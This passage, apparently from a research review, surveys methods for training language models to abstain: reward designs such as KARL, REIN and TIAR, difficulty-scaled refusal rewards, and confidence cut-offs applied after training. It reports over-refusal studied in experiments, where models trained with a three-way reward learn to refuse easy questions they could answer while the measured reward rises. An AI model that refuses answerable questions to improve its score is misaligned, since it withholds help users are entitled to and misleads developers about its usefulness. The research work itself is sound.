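Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model may not recover. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the initial model, which ought to pull it back if it starts refusing everything. Let P be the probability that the model answers, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ the same log-odds in the initial model, and β the strength of the penalty. Then:

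push from the reward = P(1 − P) × expected reward for answering

pull towards the initial model = P(1 − P) × β × (v₀ − v)

Both forces contain the factor P(1 − P), so they shrink together as the model stops answering. The factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when P is 0.0001.

The same problem occurs within a single group of eight replies when all eight are refusals. Each reply gets a reward of 0, which is also the group's average, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, even if it could have answered correctly. When each reply has a 1% chance of being an answer, 92% of groups contain only refusals.

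The collapse in their analysis requires three conditions:

- Answering every training question would lose points on average.
- The questions share parameters, so learning to refuse one makes the model more likely to refuse others.
- Refusal is an action that the model can choose during training.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on 40% of the questions and a 5% chance on the rest. Under the three-way reward, answering everything earns an average of −0.18 points per question, while answering only the easy questions earns 0.36. If the model learns to refuse everything, the developer sees the average reward rise from −0.18 to 0, even though the model has become useless. If each question had its own parameter for refusal, the model would learn to answer the easy ones and refuse the others.

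Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. The model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result, so the hard questions caused the model to refuse the easy ones. In a single run, a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the easy questions.

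The researchers mixed the questions so that answering all of them would lose points, and made the model choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse. Ordinary training does not always go so badly. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, models trained with the standard three-way reward still answered between 20% and 90% of the questions, depending on the model and the question collection.

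Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predict whether a model will keep answering or collapse into saying "I don't know". In one setting, a small model solved school mathematics problems, earning r points for a right answer, b for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. They predicted that the model would keep answering if its initial success rate times r was greater than b. Across seven settings, no run above this threshold collapsed. Some runs slightly below it also avoided collapse because the model's success rate rose quickly enough.

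Adding one point to every outcome of the three-way reward gives r = 2 and b = 1, so the initial success rate must exceed 50%. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on Natural Questions, that rate was about 41% for Llama and 34% for Qwen2.5-7B. After training with the three-way reward, Llama refused 54% of the questions and Qwen refused 83%, which is consistent with the direction of the prediction. However, Bottman and Oblomkov did not divide by the standard deviation, and they note that doing so changes the threshold.

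### Judging each question by the model's current answers

Gao and colleagues' alternative, KARL, rewards a refusal only if the model seems unable to answer the question at that point in training. The model replies to each question eight times. If at least one reply is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and refusals earn −1. If none is right, refusals earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

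With fixed data, the target for Zhu and colleagues' question about Scottish league teams would always be a refusal. Under KARL, a refusal would lose its reward in any group where the model gave the right number even once.

This reward also sets a lower confidence threshold for answering. Suppose the other seven replies are all answers, each with a probability p of being right. A refusal earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, so answering has the higher expected reward when p > (1 − p)⁷, which means p above about 20%. The rule has a weakness when the model refuses often. If the other seven replies are all refusals, an eighth refusal earns +1 because the group contains no right answer, even if the model could have answered correctly.

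KARL's first stage guards against this. For half of the questions, a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so a group containing only wrong answers and refusals has no effect on training. The other half use the adaptive reward, which keeps some refusals in the model's replies. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and refusals for Llama 3.1 8B after training on Natural Questions.

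| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 71.6 / 27.1 / 1.3 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 55.4 / 8.7 / 35.9 | 27.9 / 6.5 / 65.6 | 10.3 / 1.9 / 87.8 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 76.8 / 23.2 / 0 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0 | 82.4 / 17.6 / 0 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 61.4 / 6.3 / 32.3 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 |
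| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 67.9 / 8.6 / 23.5 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 |

Training with rewards worked better than training on fixed data here. On TriviaQA, KARL's share of right answers was 12.5 points higher than R-Tuning's, with almost the same number of wrong ones. On Natural Questions, KARL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Even the fixed three-way reward beat R-Tuning on both measures in three of the four collections.

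KARL's advantage over the fixed reward is less certain. On Natural Questions, KARL gave 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right one. With Qwen, the extra answers on the same collection were more often wrong than right. Llama's gains on the other three collections are much clearer. On BioASQ, 77% of the extra answers were right.

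KARL's results also depend on its training settings. With four replies per question instead of eight, it got only 32.2% right on Natural Questions. A model with a 10% chance of being right gets at least one right answer in four tries 34% of the time, compared with 57% in eight, so smaller groups make more questions look impossible. When Llama trained on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it learned to refuse only 0.5% of the test questions. If the first stage rewarded only right answers on every question, the model stopped refusing altogether, so the second stage had no refusals to reward.

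*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule with sixteen replies and rewards refusal only when none of them is right. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 94% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and got 91% of those right. With R-Tuning, it answered 82% and got 84% of those right. REIN also trains the model to assess its reasoning before it answers, so the refusal reward may not explain all of the gain.

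*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the success rate among the current attempts, p̂, leaving out refusals, so it does not treat a group of refusals as proof that the model lacks the answer. The method adds 1 − 2p̂ to the score of each refusal, which encourages refusal on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. If a refusal earns 1 − 2p and an answer 2p − 1, the break-even chance of being correct is still 50%, although the paper presents this fixed threshold as a flaw in the three-way reward. Only the gap between the two rewards on either side of the threshold has grown. The method beat the three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets in a single training run, which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

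### A reward that depends on the question's difficulty

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents, which look up Wikipedia passages before they answer. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. When refusing earned a fixed 0.05 points, an agent trained from the original Qwen2.5-7B refused 99.9% of the questions. The researchers say refusal spread partly because searching takes much more work than refusing.

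Their method makes the refusal reward one minus the estimated chance of success. To get the estimate, they first test a version of the agent that never refuses. They then raise the estimate to a power γ between 0 and 1, which they call the "courage" factor:

refusal reward = 1 − p^γ

With γ at 1, the break-even chance is again 50%. At 0.2, the best setting in the experiments, an agent with a 10% chance of success would get a reward of 0.37 for refusing, and answering has the higher expected reward once the chance of success is above about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the refusal reward when the agent refuses more of a batch than the estimates imply, and raises it when the agent refuses less. Only this adjustment responds to what the agent has learned. The estimate for each question doesn't change during training, so it can become outdated, as a fixed target can.

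The method worked well when the agent first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searches. Averaged over three collections, a version with no refusal reward answered 55.2% of the questions correctly and refused 1.2%. With the new reward, it answered 52.9% correctly and refused 19.2%, so about 87% of the extra refusals replaced wrong answers. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 led to about as many wrong answers as the new reward, but only 48.8% of the questions were answered correctly. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.125 reduced the refusal rate from 38% to 12.5%, though each setting required a new training run.

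### Refusing after the answer

Che and colleagues propose taking refusal out of training. In their version, the model always answers and gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = 2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

Because of the last term, the model scores highest on average when the confidence it reports matches its chance of being right. The extra points for a right answer are also necessary. Without them, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.79 points on average if it reported 30%, but could score a full point by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting 0%. After training, the developer chooses a cut-off and withholds answers with lower confidence. On the mixture that had caused the collapse, coverage for the 1.5B model rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose too.

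*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* trains only for accuracy. A right answer earns +1 and anything else earns −1. After training, the developer chooses a certainty signal and a cut-off for answering. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, training each model separately on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared it with R-Tuning, TruthRL's three-way reward, and UCPO, which recalculates the score for refusals during training. Every method started from the same models and used the same training questions.

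For each trained model, they set the cut-off so that their method answered the same share of questions as that model. The table shows the percentage of answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations of model and collection. The share of questions answered differs between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Method compared | Its own errors | Initial model, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, probe |
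|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.3 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

The R-Tuning result is the strongest evidence against fixed data. Applying a semantic-entropy cut-off to the initial model, without any training, gave fewer errors than R-Tuning in all nine combinations. But the comparison used the main version of R-Tuning and counted "I am unsure" as a refusal. That version's training targets include answers the model did not know, so the result may not hold for data with "I don't know" as the target.

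TruthRL's lead over the initial model came from better answers, since its refusals were no better targeted than those based on semantic entropy. About 84% of its refusals were on questions the initial model had got wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. Accuracy training also provides most of TruthRL's gain.

Across three settings of the refusal reward, the accuracy-trained model with a probe had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. That lead comes from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. Its error rate was 5.1 points lower with the probe than with TruthRL. On the other two models, the probe did 0.3 points worse on average. Accuracy training also made certainty signals less reliable in some cases, especially for Llama. The probe lost less reliability because the researchers trained a new one on the model's activations after accuracy training.

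### Cut-offs on new questions

A developer can change an answering threshold quickly, but the threshold may not suit a new kind of question. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to judge whether Qwen3-14B's answers were right, and calibrated it on TriviaQA. Compared with using the original model's judgement of its own answers, the component raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. The system therefore gave about 11 more right answers per hundred questions without giving more wrong ones.

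On Natural Questions, the new component also scored better than the original model's judgement but worse than refusing every question. Terven and colleagues also tried several forms of reinforcement learning on the same model, and none gave a consistent gain. They used only 504 training questions for reinforcement learning, compared with 2,000 for the component, so these results are weak evidence about how reinforcement learning would perform with more data.

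Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same difficulty with a cut-off on a model's recalibrated judgement of its own answers. With that judgement calibrated on TriviaQA, a 75% cut-off did worse on PopQA than simply telling the model it could refuse.

Stating the threshold in the prompt did not work as a substitute. Across twelve versions of four open models, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% then changed that rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B on refusal data in which the target response depended on the threshold in the prompt. The trained model did not consistently follow thresholds missing from its training data, and adding one line to the prompt stopped it from refusing.

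### Choosing between the methods

| | Fixed refusal data | Rewards | Threshold after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Needed to select by correctness, but not by certainty | Needed to mark every sampled answer | Needed for accuracy training, probes and calibration, but not for semantic entropy |
| Training cost | One to ten answers per question, then supervised fine-tuning | Usually 5 to 16 answers per question on each pass, often marked by a large model | None for the initial model; as high as for rewards with accuracy training |
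| Cost in use | One reply | One reply | One answer, plus up to ten more for semantic entropy |
| Changing the refusal rate | New data and training | New training, sometimes with little effect | Move the cut-off |
| Known failures | Outdated targets, and over-refusal on new collections | Runaway refusal, or none if the training questions are too easy | Confidently wrong answers, and cut-offs that do not suit new questions |

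Training with rewards takes considerable computation even in small experiments. Pan and colleagues used about 107 hours of GPU time to train one model for 20 steps on 656 questions, and in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, four of the eight GPUs only ran the model that marked the answers. Thresholds take more computation in use than trained refusal because, as with FISCORE, the model must write a full answer even when the user will never see it.

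Only *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares fixed data, rewards and thresholds on the same models and questions at equal coverage. Gao and colleagues also used the same models and questions, but they compared only fixed data and rewards, and at different coverage. None of these studies includes CRaFT or GRAIT, so there is no direct evidence on whether the better fixed-data methods would close the gap. No study in this group compares KARL or the search-agent reward with accuracy training followed by a cut-off.

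The KARL results suggest roughly what that last comparison might find. Llama trained to give right answers, with no reward for refusing, got 56.3% of Natural Questions right and 43.7% wrong. To match KARL, a cut-off would have to keep 76% of those right answers and discard 62% of the wrong ones. If the certainty scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the scores would need an AUROC of about 0.76. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, so a simple cut-off could plausibly do as well as KARL if training for accuracy doesn't weaken the signal too much.
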